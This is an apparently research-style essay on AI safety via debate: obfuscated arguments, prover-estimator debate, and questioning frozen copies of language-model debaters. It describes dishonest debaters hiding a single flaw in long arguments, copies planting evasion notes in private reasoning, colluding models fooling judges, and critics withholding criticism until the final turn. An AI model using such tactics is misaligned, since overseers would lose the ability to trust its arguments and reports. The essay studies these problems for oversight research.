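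In theory, a single system is enough for robust tasks and database lookups, though Chen and colleagues ran no experiments. Their methods don't replace the second debater when a single error matters. Their opening example is also a contract, but if one bad clause among 1,000 is enough to ruin it, the robust method needs more than 2,000 checks, while reading every clause takes 1,000. With two debaters, and clauses that people agree about, the opponent points to the bad clause and the judge needs one human judgment.

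Both approaches struggle when every clause matters and people disagree about the clauses. The debate protocol then has a large *K*, and the contract isn't robust. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and using the majority answer. This makes each answer more reliable, but it doesn't help a lone system's judge find the one bad clause.

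## Why consistent answers do not expose obfuscated arguments

By December 2020 the OpenAI debate rules included cross-examination, but dishonest debaters could still win. Barnes and Christiano found that a debater can often build a long argument for a false answer in which nearly every step is true and nobody, not even its author, knows which step is false. They called this an obfuscated argument and said they had no fix for it.

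Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but a single bad step is enough to ruin the argument, and there are too many steps to search for it. The honest debater's most accurate reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which sounds weak. A judge who checks one step will almost certainly find that it is true.

### A recipe for hiding a mistake from yourself

To defend a doubtful answer, the debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then asserts the sub-claim, asserts that it implies the answer, and defends each assertion in the same way.

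If the answer is wrong, then the sub-claim, the step from it to the answer, or both must be wrong. The debater doesn't know which, and can answer consistently without knowing.

Barnes and Christiano show this exactly in formal logic, where "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be a false answer, say "9 is prime". Let A be a claim that neither debater can check, such as "the 10³⁰th digit of π is even". Alice, the dishonest debater, makes two statements:

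- (1) A.
- (2) If A, then F.

Because F is false, statement 2 is true exactly when A is false, so one of the two statements is always false. To defend them, Alice picks two more claims that neither side can check, B and C, and splits each statement in two:

- (1.1) If B, then A.
- (1.2) If statement 1.1 holds, then A.
- (2.1) If C, then statement 2 holds.
- (2.2) If statement 2.1 holds, then statement 2 holds.

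Statements 1.1 and 1.2 together do prove A, and 2.1 and 2.2 together do prove statement 2. The reasoning is sound, but one of the four starting points is false:

| A | The other claim that matters | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |

In the second row, statement 2.1 is true because its condition, C, is false. But statement 2 is false because A is true and F is false, so statement 2.2 has a true condition and a false conclusion.

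If A, B and C are independent and each as likely true as false, each of the four statements has a 25% chance of being the false one. Alice can keep splitting the statements, and after ten doublings there are 1,024 of them and still only one is false. Bob, the honest debater, has to guess which branch to pick at every split, so he reaches the false statement about once in 1,024 debates. In the others, the judge checks a true statement and Alice wins. After twenty doublings, Bob wins about one debate in a million.

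In the prime count, Bob could count the primes in each half himself, so he always knew which half was wrong.

A judge would be suspicious of an argument that uses digits of π to show that 9 is prime, so the recipe for obfuscated arguments requires relevant sub-claims. As far as Barnes and Christiano can tell, the recipe works for every physics question they had been studying, and their examples involve an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At every early split it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without going through every statement.

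This is an existence claim by the people who wrote the arguments. When a commenter asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaw, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes has since become less sure of the recipe. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about a later protocol, she thought it "definitely plausible" that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

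### What the copies can tell Bob

The letting agent had to give two answers about what "close" meant because neither answer alone supported the whole argument. Alice needs only one set of answers, so she can fix the meaning of every statement in advance and have all her copies repeat it. If Bob asks ten copies what statement 2.1 means, they all give the same precise reply, and if he asks whether it is true, they all say yes. Her statements conflict with the facts about A, B and C, but neither she nor her copies know those facts.

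Clear answers were enough for the tenant, who knew how far away the station was. Bob gets equally clear answers but has no such fact to check them against. Asking more private questions doesn't help, because the answers only tell him what Alice claims, which he already knew. In the NEXP proof, Bob can work out which step is wrong because he has unlimited computing power, but here he can't.

A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised a different case, in which the dishonest debater knows where the flaw is and its opponent doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If the dishonest debater were a much stronger model or a very different one, it could use arguments that its opponent couldn't answer. Copies of that debater would also know where the flaw is, but they would have a strong incentive not to reveal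 it.

Asking for probabilities helps Bob a little. Suppose Alice's copies admit that each of the 1,024 statements has a 0.1% chance of being false. If those chances were independent, the whole argument would have only about a 36% chance of being sound, and Bob could point out that this hardly supports Alice's confidence. But Alice would still be consistent if she said that the doubts all concern the same unlikely possibility, which would leave her conclusion 99.9% safe, or if her copies said they were certain of every statement.

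### The same doubts about an honest argument

Barnes and Christiano think that a judge who rejected every argument of this form would also reject honest arguments. They illustrate the problem by asking whether RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes, has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says that a standard test shows RSA-2048 is composite (not prime) and gives a proof that the test works. The proof first shows that a certain lemma is true, then that the lemma implies the test is always right about composite numbers. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but identifying a false one every time would amount to factoring RSA-2048.

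(As written, the example has a small gap. One of the two factors is always larger than the square root of RSA-2048, so for any X below that, the honest debater knows that the second claim is false. The dishonest debater can close the gap by claiming only that there is no factor up to the square root, which implies that the number is prime. That range contains more than 10³⁰⁸ numbers, so it takes about 1,024 halvings to get down to one of them.)

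But the dishonest debater can also say that one of the two steps in the honest proof must be wrong and that it doesn't know which. As each side expands its argument, the debate reaches a statement that one debater calls certain and the other calls very likely but possibly false. A judge who looks at one statement can't tell which argument it came from, because the statement is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one.

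The 2020 rules let the honest debater express this doubt accurately. It can say that the first claim is 50% likely to be true and that, if the first is true, the second has a 0% chance of being true. But this only describes the doubt, and the dishonest debater can make a matching statement about the lemma.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe that RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that it is sound, while failing to find a factor would be little evidence that the number is prime. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument, which seems a fair point for a proof this short.

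Barnes and Christiano worry more about cases where the honest and obfuscated arguments look alike. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. In the physics debates, the honest arguments also grew long and depended on many steps. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 statements. At the points where the argument ended, the largest difference between the debaters' probabilities was about 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

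The judge also cannot require debaters to give their real reasons for believing an answer. An expert may have used a shortcut learned from experience and have to replace it with a longer argument that a layperson can follow. A commenter suggested that the honest debater should start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the honest debater's reason might be only a feeling, from having solved many physics problems, that approaching the question this way makes things messy. Such a feeling is hard to defend step by step.

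### From NEXP to MA

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources. In complexity-theory terms, they find that the guarantee shrinks from NEXP to MA if the debaters run in polynomial time.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and may lie, sends Arthur a single written proof. Arthur runs in polynomial time, may toss coins, and decides whether to accept it. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if some proof makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3 whenever the answer is yes, and no proof makes him accept with probability above 1/3 whenever the answer is no. Without the coins, MA would be NP. MA lies inside PSPACE, so this guarantee is smaller than the one even plain debate offers when its debaters have unlimited computing power.

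No polynomial-time search can find a single unknown flaw in an argument with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so a debater can't use such an argument to establish anything. If the debaters can check an argument in full, its author can write it down as Merlin, the prover, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can act as Arthur, the verifier. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit on what debaters can establish.

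Barnes and Christiano don't claim to have proved that MA is the exact limit, and they allow for an exception. Random search also works if an argument is robust, as with the tasks that Chen and colleagues consider, because an invalid argument then contains many errors. For a fragile argument of 1,024 steps with a single flaw, a judge needs about 3,070 random debates to be 95% sure of finding it, which is about three times as many checks as reading every step once.

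Long but fragile arguments may be the important ones. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about many more things than they could prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. A model that has learned good concepts from data may be in the same position, and its opponent can choose arguments in which those concepts don't help the model find the flaw.

### When a copy concedes a general principle

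Cross-examination might still help Bob win without finding the mistake. He could ask a copy of Alice about a general principle and, if the copy accepts it, show the judge that her conclusion can't be right.

A commenter on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) illustrated this problem with an inventor whose box supposedly produces electricity forever. You have to argue against the inventor in front of your boss, who has never heard that perpetual motion is impossible and can see the box producing a little electricity.

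Rohin Shah gave several replies. You could argue that a little electricity is poor evidence of an endless supply. You could recurse on the claim that perpetual motion is impossible until you reach an experiment the boss can carry out, though Shah expected this to run into obfuscated arguments. If you understand the inventor's trick, you can explain it, but this fails when you and the inventor both know from theory that the box can't work and neither of you knows where the inventor's case goes wrong. Or you could cross-examine the inventor to show that in other contexts it agrees such machines are impossible. Shah roughly described cross-examination as wiping the inventor's memory and asking a new question.

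The commenter objected that both debaters are the same AI, so the inventor can use any tactic its opponent can. Shah answered that this is harmless, because an honest debater gives the same answer in every context and only a dishonest one has to change it. Penalising inconsistency therefore gives honesty an advantage in training.

That advantage probably depends on how much the copy remembers. A frozen copy remembers that it is defending the box, so it can say that the law has exceptions and that this box is one, and every other copy can say the same. A copy with no memory of the debate has no record of what it has to protect, so it is more likely to give the ordinary answer. Training might produce a model that denies the law in every context, but that model would have to deny it even in debates where the law would help it win.

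A concession is most useful when it leads to a contradiction in one short step. Suppose a copy agrees that the standard test never classifies a prime number as composite. The judge can run the test on RSA-2048 in an instant, see that it classifies the number as composite, and reject the claim that the number is prime, even though no one has found a factor.

The boss has a harder job, because the inventor can accept the law and then say that the sun has produced energy for as long as anyone can tell. To see why this doesn't support the claim about the box, the boss has to know that the sun is using up fuel. The commenter thought that a judge would need ideas such as entropy to handle this, and noted that the simple form of the law isn't quite correct, because mass can turn into energy. Shah replied that the boss needs to understand only the claim the debate ends on. He also didn't expect judges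 to be so far behind the debaters that no amount of explanation would help, and he wanted to keep the gap small.

Even a judge who understands the principle has to decide how much it counts against an argument with no visible flaw. A judge in 1915 who always sided with the accepted principle would have rejected the idea that continents move. In the physics debates, the expert often had no law for a copy to concede, only a sense that an approach was messy. A copy might agree that it is messy, but the judge does not know how often messy arguments turn out to be wrong.

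### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability, and Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns points only if she is right, judged by Bob's own probabilities in the next round or by human judgment in the last. If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither of them knows which, Bob can give each a one-in-ten chance of being false, and Alice can't reliably earn points by challenging any of those estimates. The protocol still enforces consistency by having a copy of Alice with no memory of the debate supply the relevant pieces of her proof in the last round, so that they all come from a single proof.

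The drawback is that Bob can also spread doubt over a true argument, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. For a majority vote among studies of which two thirds agree, ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If all of *q* sub-claims have to hold, ρ is *q*. Honest Alice's guaranteed reward after *d* rounds of splitting is 1/ρ^(*d*+1). For ten rounds of two sub-claims that must both hold, it is 1/2,048, which is no better than the one in 1,024 that Bob got by guessing. The protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects true arguments if Alice can only make them in an unstable form.

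Barnes argued in 2025 that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post. She said the problem had always been how to accept good long arguments, since a judge could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She conceded that honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments by relying on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, thought that most people who knew about the problem should change their minds significantly, because they hadn't seen it as only a matter of accepting good arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't resolved whether most questions have stable arguments. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

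The first attempt to train language models this way provides little evidence about the dispute. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long reading passages, with stronger models checking the final claims. The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's reward was mostly negative, and its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. In the abstract, Guan and Hou report that agents settled on strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but in their measurements the prover barely changed from its starting point. They say the result doesn't refute the protocol. Their debates were shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation.

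## Running frozen-copy questioning with language models

A developer can restore a language model to an earlier state because the model retains nothing between calls. On each call, its weights (the numbers set by training) and the text it is given determine how likely each possible continuation is. A frozen copy of a debater is therefore the same weights, run with the same settings on the same text up to the chosen moment.

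### What has to be restored

"The same text" means everything the model had in its input, which is usually much more than the transcript the judge reads:

- The instructions, including which answer the debater has to defend.
- The transcript as that debater saw it. If both debaters write at the same time, the copy must not see what its opponent wrote in that round.
- Any private reasoning the model wrote before its visible statement.
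- Tool results. If the debater searched the web in round 2, the copy needs the page that the search returned then, because a new search could return a different one.
- Notes. If the debater keeps notes in a file, the file has to go back to its earlier version. Otherwise the live debater could use it to tell its copies what to say.

If a copy may use tools while answering, the tools must also be restored to their earlier state, since a shared folder could reveal how the debate went. The settings include how much randomness the model uses and how long it may reason. With no randomness, ten copies will give practically the same answer to the same question, so asking more than one adds little.

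A debater's weights stay the same within a debate but change as training continues. A developer who wants to question a debater from last week's training run needs the version that took part in the debate.

### Private reasoning and honest contradictions

In January 2026, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues reported in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces discarded a model's private reasoning after each turn. A model that chose something in private would then have no record of its choice.

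One test of frozen-copy questioning uses the guessing game Hangman, where the model picks a secret word and a player guesses letters. At some point a program splits the conversation into branches. In one branch it asks the model to reveal the word. In each of the others it asks a yes-or-no question: whether the word is some other candidate that fits the letters so far. A consistent model confirms the word it revealed and rejects the rest. Chat models without private memory failed this test regardless of size, and so did systems that only add a searchable store of past conversation.

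Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a better model would still have this problem. Suppose the letters so far fit both "lake" and "game", and the player asks whether the word is "lake". A model that sees only the public conversation has the same input whichever word it picked, so its chance of saying yes is the same in both cases. To be consistent, it would have to always say yes if it picked "lake" and never say yes if it picked "game".

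The proof assumes that the model could have picked either word. A model that always picked "game" would pass without any memory. An honest debater's copy can often pass without memory too, because it can work out the one sensible reading of a sound argument from the argument itself.

But some honest statements rest on a choice that isn't stated in the text. Suppose an honest debater writes that one of three studies has a sampling error that reverses its result. In its private reasoning, the debater worked out that this was the second study. A copy without that reasoning, asked which study it meant, has to redo the analysis quickly and might name the third, which has a smaller, harmless error. The questioner can then show the judge a contradiction, although the debater never changed its mind.

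The live debater needs its old reasoning as well, or it may be the one that gives the wrong answer in round 5. Baldelli and colleagues found that keeping all of a model's private reasoning is enough in principle to keep it consistent, but the text grows quickly. They propose a short private memory that the model updates each turn, and this also restored consistency. In a debate, the developer would have to save a version of that memory after every statement.

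### The procedure and its cost

With language models, the 2020 rule could run like this:

1. After each statement, a program saves the debater's full input and output, the model version and the settings.
2. The questioner picks a statement and writes a question of up to 200 characters.
3. The program starts ten fresh copies from the saved point and adds the question at the end of each one's text.
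4. Each copy answers in up to 200 characters. It can't see the other copies or write to any file that they or the live debater can read.
5. The program gives the ten answers to the questioner, who decides what to dispute.
6. If the questioner wants to use an exchange as evidence, the program puts it in the transcript, and the judge can trust that the wording is accurate.

A debate with six rounds, two debaters and ten questions per turn needs 6 × 2 × 10 = 120 short calls to answer the questions, in addition to the 12 main statements. Writing the questions takes more calls, but a questioner can write all ten for a turn in one call if later questions don't depend on earlier answers.

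The length of these calls matters more than their number. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about four characters each in English. A question and its answer are about 50 tokens each, but the copy also has to process everything the debater had read and written by then. Suppose the instructions and problem take 2,000 tokens, and each statement consists of 1,000 tokens of private reasoning and 60 visible ones. If all the questions concern the statement just made, the totals are:

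| | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 12 main statements | 58,000 | 13,000 |
| 120 questions to copies | 709,000 | 6,000 |
| 120 questions, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer | 709,000 | 126,000 |

The ten copies in a turn start from identical text, so almost all the reading is repetition. The model computes a set of numbers for each token, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. A server can store the numbers for the shared text and reuse them for every copy. Each copy then has to process only the question, which reduces the new reading from 709,000 tokens to 6,000.

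Providers may still charge for stored text. At a tenth of the normal price, the 120 questions would cost about as much to read as 76,000 ordinary tokens, slightly more than the main debate. The saving also depends on leaving the beginning of the text unchanged, so if the developer adds "you are a copy" to the opening instructions, the server has to process everything again.

Storage doesn't reduce the cost of writing. If the copies reason before they answer, they write ten times as much as the debaters do in the main debate.

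A 2026 experiment by Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, gives a rough idea of the cost. For each problem, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning switched off, and cost about $500, or roughly one cent a call. At that rate, 120 extra calls would add a little over a dollar to a debate. This is cheap for a single important question, but 50,000 training debates would need six million extra calls, costing about $57,000.

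One way to save money is to read an answer's probability directly instead of sampling many answers. Arcadia Alignment's judge gives its verdict in a single token, and the program reads the probability that the model assigned to that token. A program could do the same when it asks a frozen copy a yes-or-no question. One call would give the probability of "yes", such as 90%, more precisely than ten sampled answers would. This works only when the copy answers without reasoning first.

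### Questions that reveal the dispute

The copy can infer from a question's wording which claim is under attack, as in the prime example. Even a neutral question such as "What does 'close' mean?" shows that somebody cares about the word.

The program could ask about several phrases after every statement, so that a question about "close" would no longer be a sign of trouble. Once a dispute has begun, a separate model that has seen only the earlier text could write the questions, but someone would still have to tell it which phrase to ask about.

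A developer can measure how much a question reveals by giving a fresh model the copy's text and the question, and having it guess which of two claims the debate went on to dispute. If the model is right much more than half the time, the question is leaking information about the dispute.

All this assumes that the questioner wants to catch its opponent. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and that misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. Frozen copies don't solve this, because a colluding questioner can use its 200 characters to tell the copy what to say.

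### Copies that avoid committing themselves

A copy can easily detect cross-examination, because a question appears where its opponent's objections would normally be. If specific answers lose debates, training will favour vague ones, such as "close by any normal standard".

Restoring private reasoning makes it easier for a dishonest debater to evade questions. Before making its statement, the debater could write in its reasoning, "if asked what 'close' means, don't give a distance". Every copy would start with that instruction, so their answers would be consistent but useless to the questioner.

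Forcing a choice would prevent this. Baldelli and colleagues let their models answer only "yes" or "no", partly so that a program could read the replies. But in a debate, an honest debater may have meant something that isn't among the options. A compromise is to let the copy reject the options if it supplies a definition that the judge can apply, such as a distance in miles or a range written with < and >. The judge could then treat a rejection without a definition as no support for the claim. That would be unfair to debaters whose claims can't be defined precisely, such as whether viruses are alive.

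How often copies would hedge is unknown. A search found no study of whether copies of a model notice this kind of questioning or change their answers because of it.

### Debaters built on different models

The 2020 argument assumes that each debater can predict how the other's copies will answer, because both are the same model. Debates between models from different companies don't meet this condition. One example is *Arguing for the Truth*, a small course project in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet debated Gemini 1.5 Pro, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge.

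Predicting the copies' answers matters little for a single ambiguous word, because the questioner can ask them ten questions instead. It matters in a long computation, where there is too much to ask about. The questioner could simulate the answers if the protocol let it run the opponent's model freely, but the simulations would take more compute.

Using one model on both sides also has a drawback, because the two debaters may share blind spots. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) always paired a critic with a weaker judge from the same model family, and a reader similarly suggested that the critic might systematically miss the same errors as the judge.

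The search also found no study that measures how well one model predicts another's answers in a debate. Such an experiment would take little compute. Before each question, the program would ask the debater to predict the copy's answer, then compare the debater's accuracy when the copy runs the same model with its accuracy when the copy runs a different one.

### How the judge should weigh a contradiction

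The 2020 rules let a questioner show the judge the worst of ten answers. The program could put that answer in context by showing the tally next to it, for example "8 of 10 copies said walking distance". (How large a majority has to be before it means anything depends on how much a model's answers vary by chance.)

Experiments also suggest that language models acting as judges tend to believe the critic. Elasky and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models and found that the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. They warn that the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but they think the judge was probably just approving what the critic said. Such a judge would probably accept any claim that the opponent had contradicted itself, even a false one.

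Judges may also punish debaters for honestly changing their minds. With reasoning switched off, Arcadia Alignment's critics often listed several supposed flaws, realised they weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. By then the judge was very suspicious of them. An honest debater who corrects a mistake in round 4 would look just as bad next to a copy from round 2 that still makes the mistake.

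The questioner will also present a contradiction as dramatically as it can. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that their critic used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They had to limit the length of its visible output because accuracy collapsed in early experiments without a limit. Having the program present the two contradictory statements in a fixed format, with no commentary, would be safer.

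The judge could then check whether the statements conflict and, if they do, whether the live debater's current argument depends on the version its copies reject and whether the debater has openly said it was correcting an earlier mistake. The letting agent fails all three checks. The debater who mixed up two studies fails the first, may pass the second if its argument works with either study, and passes the third only if it notices the mix-up.

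### Why there may be no stable way to play

Training on this game might never converge. Barnes and colleagues illustrate why with rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, where teammates lose unless they make the same move.

Suppose both players on team B choose at random and both players on team A always play rock. Team A wins whenever B's players mismatch (six times in nine) or both play scissors (once in nine). It loses only when B's players both play paper (once in nine). Random play is therefore a poor strategy, because the teammates usually mismatch.

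The same is true whatever the other team does. (Count it as a draw if both teams mismatch.) Let *wᵢ* be what team A gains by matching on move *i* compared with not matching, which is never less than zero. If A's two players choose move *i* with probabilities *pᵢ* and *rᵢ*, their expected gain is

Σ *pᵢ* *rᵢ* *wᵢ*.

This is largest when both players always choose the move with the highest *wᵢ*, so each team's best reply is always one fixed move. A stable pair of strategies would therefore have to be two fixed moves, but every fixed move loses to another. If team A settles on rock, team B learns paper, then team A learns scissors, and so on.

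Game theory guarantees a stable point if only one player changes strategy at a time. In this game, that point is all four players choosing at random, since nobody gains by changing alone. But teammates are copies of one model, so training changes them together, and a pair does better if both switch to rock.

In a debate, the moves are the possible meanings of an ambiguous claim. A dishonest debater might learn to mean "by car", then switch to "on foot" once its opponent learns to attack the first meaning. An honest debater doesn't have this problem, because it loses nothing if its opponent knows what it meant. Barnes and colleagues argue that if the judge prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, and two honest debaters would have no reason to change.

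This doesn't help a debater who has to defend a wrong answer. Many experiments assign sides, so half the debaters in training are in that position. Letting debaters choose their own answers would remove part of the problem. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's design, the first debater proposes its own solution, but the second always attacks it, even if it is correct.

Hidden reasoning would restore stability because it can hold the kind of shared secret that the 2020 design gave up, such as a meaning picked at random. The opponent could no longer predict the copies' answers. The alternative is to show each debater's reasoning to its opponent but not to the judge, like the notes in the human debates. Elasky and colleagues do something similar by letting both debaters see why the critic chose its position. Showing the reasoning lets the opponent predict the answers, but the game loses its stable point,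 and debaters may learn to leave their plans out of the reasoning.

All of this is theory. It is possible that training would cycle so slowly, or among such similar strategies, that it wouldn't matter.

### Debate experiments from 2023 to 2026

Two searches of arXiv and one of the wider web turned up no published debate experiment with frozen copies. The searches were for debates in which someone questions an earlier copy of the opponent or the judge questions the debaters. They were narrow, so such an experiment may exist. Existing debate experiments either allow no questions or put them to a live system that has seen the exchange so far.

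Several studies let the judge ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the study with New York University debaters, recommends that judges be able to ask for clarification and place burdens on debaters. Its judges did significantly better with debate than with a single adviser, whom they could question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, one version of the protocol let the judge question either debater, and the debaters had seen the earlier rounds. Human judges did no better with this version than with ordinary debate, so *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) left it out and let the judge ask questions only in the single-adviser comparison.

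The same is true of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title gives its main result. Its debaters wrote simultaneously in each of three turns. They defended fixed statements, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words.

In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), four models from different companies debate in eight scheduled turns, including a cross-examination turn of exactly five sentences. The study measures how closely each turn resembles earlier arguments, so it can't show whether questions expose a change of meaning. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) proposed borrowing similar turns from competitive human debate. One researcher replied that extra roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyse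 and may weaken the benefit of training a model against itself.

The rest have no questions at all:

- In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, each debater wrote one statement and never saw its opponent's. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as both judge and debaters trained. These debaters knew as little about the coming dispute as a frozen copy would, but nobody asked them anything.
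- Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used two simultaneous turns. Training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.
- In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable judges did better at debate, while the debaters' own performance stayed flat as they became more capable.
- Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing to the first critique. With Claude Opus models on logic puzzles, the judge scored 0.773 with rebuttals and 0.761 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The accompanying paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), lists what the judge sees in each version, and none includes an answer to a question.
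- In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, a rebuttal round made the chosen solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles, and less accurate on formal proofs.
- Brown-Cohen and Kenton's training recovered about 45% of the gap between training with an AI judge alone and training with the correct answers.

The weak results for rebuttals are limited evidence against adding more exchange between debaters. Most of these runs last one to three rounds, so there would be little later text to withhold from a frozen copy. The 2026 runs also mostly use mathematics, code and puzzles, where a critic can point to a failing test case and the answer rarely depends on the meaning of a word.

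Frozen copies might still help with a problem in these short debates. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes a 2026 project in which critics learned to hold back their most valuable criticism until the last turn, when nobody could answer it. The other debater could ask a copy of the critic, frozen after its first critique, whether it had listed every serious flaw it knew of. If the copy said yes, the judge would have reason to distrust any new flaw raised in the final turn that the critic could have seen from the start. The copy could avoid this by answering "there may be others," but the judge could then ask why it hadn't named them.

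Testing whether the frozen copy itself makes a difference requires three versions of the same debates: one without questions, one with questions to the live debater, and one with questions to a frozen copy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* compared the first two with human judges and found that questions didn't help. That result is little evidence about the third, because the debaters who answered already knew what the argument was about.

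## What questioning reveals about false statements by language models

No published debate experiment seems to have questioned a frozen copy of a debater, but several groups have questioned language models that had just said something false. Their results apply to cross-examination only to the extent that those models resemble a dishonest debater. A model may say something false because it is mistaken, because someone told it to lie, or because training rewarded it for misleading people. A debater trained to win while defending a wrong answer fits the third case, which researchers have tested least.

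### What the model sees when it answers

Suppose a model claims that the Eiffel Tower is in London and, when asked when it opened, answers 1851. If the questioner then asks why London wanted a tower, the model can use that date and reply that the tower was part of the Great Exhibition, which London did hold in 1851. If the questioner instead restarts the conversation from the original claim before asking why, the model has no date to match. It may give the true reason, the Paris fair of 1889, or invent a royal jubilee.

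Going back doesn't remove the claim. Every copy still reads that the tower is in London, along with any instruction to lie, so all of them can say it is beside the Thames. They are likely to disagree only about details the claim leaves open. The same is true of frozen copies of a debater.

A questioner can also start a fresh conversation, as in Shah's idea of wiping the inventor's memory. This shows what the model says when nothing is at stake, but it can't settle what the model meant by a particular phrase, because the new conversation doesn't contain that phrase.

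### Mistaken models

In the "LM vs LM" experiments, Cohen and colleagues used a continuing conversation. The instructions told the answering model that the questions were about its claim. The examiner, usually the same model with different instructions, asked six or seven questions on average and then accepted or rejected the claim. These are the results for ChatGPT examining itself, when three separate examinations voted on each claim:

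| Questions | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts) | 76% | 3% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81% | 4% |
| Natural Questions (real users' queries) | 76% | 12% |
| PopQA (often about obscure subjects) | 84% | 15% |

Asking "are you sure?" once caught only 18% to 36% of the wrong answers.

Cohen and colleagues credit the examiner's follow-up questions for much of this, but repetition seems to have helped more in their results. They score each method with F1, which combines the share of wrong answers caught with the share of rejections that were justified. For GPT-3 on Natural Questions, F1 was 68.3 without follow-up questions, 68.5 with them, and 78.0 with a vote across three examinations. On the other question sets, follow-ups added at most four points. This slightly favors asking fresh copies again, as the 2020 rule does, over pressing one copy further.

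The false alarms came from models that contradicted their own correct claims. GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When the examiner asked which club he joined that year, GPT-3 answered Sporting, and when asked for proof, it answered that official documents confirmed this. The examiner therefore rejected the original claim.

When the examiner missed an error, the model had usually answered its questions with more wrong information. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six). Under questioning, it added that the shape has eight faces and twelve edges, with three edges meeting at each corner. Eight corners with three edges each is consistent with twelve edges, because each edge joins two corners. But in any solid of this kind, the corners minus the edges plus the faces must equal 2, and here they equal 4. The examiner missed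 this contradiction and accepted the claim. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model holds many false beliefs that agree with each other.

The detection rates are weak evidence of how well questioning would expose a debater trained to win. A mistaken model has no reason to defend its claim, so it contradicts itself by accident, where its knowledge is patchy. The false alarm rates may apply better to debate, because an honest debater has patchy knowledge too, and its questioner will be trying to make it contradict itself.

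In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked related questions in separate runs, so the model never saw its earlier answers. They wanted to find errors in systems that are better at a task than the people checking them, so they checked whether the answers together obeyed a simple rule, rather than judging any single answer. For example, rotating a chessboard with no pawns doesn't change who is winning if neither side can castle. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its score changed by more than 0.5 after a rotation or reflection in about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions.

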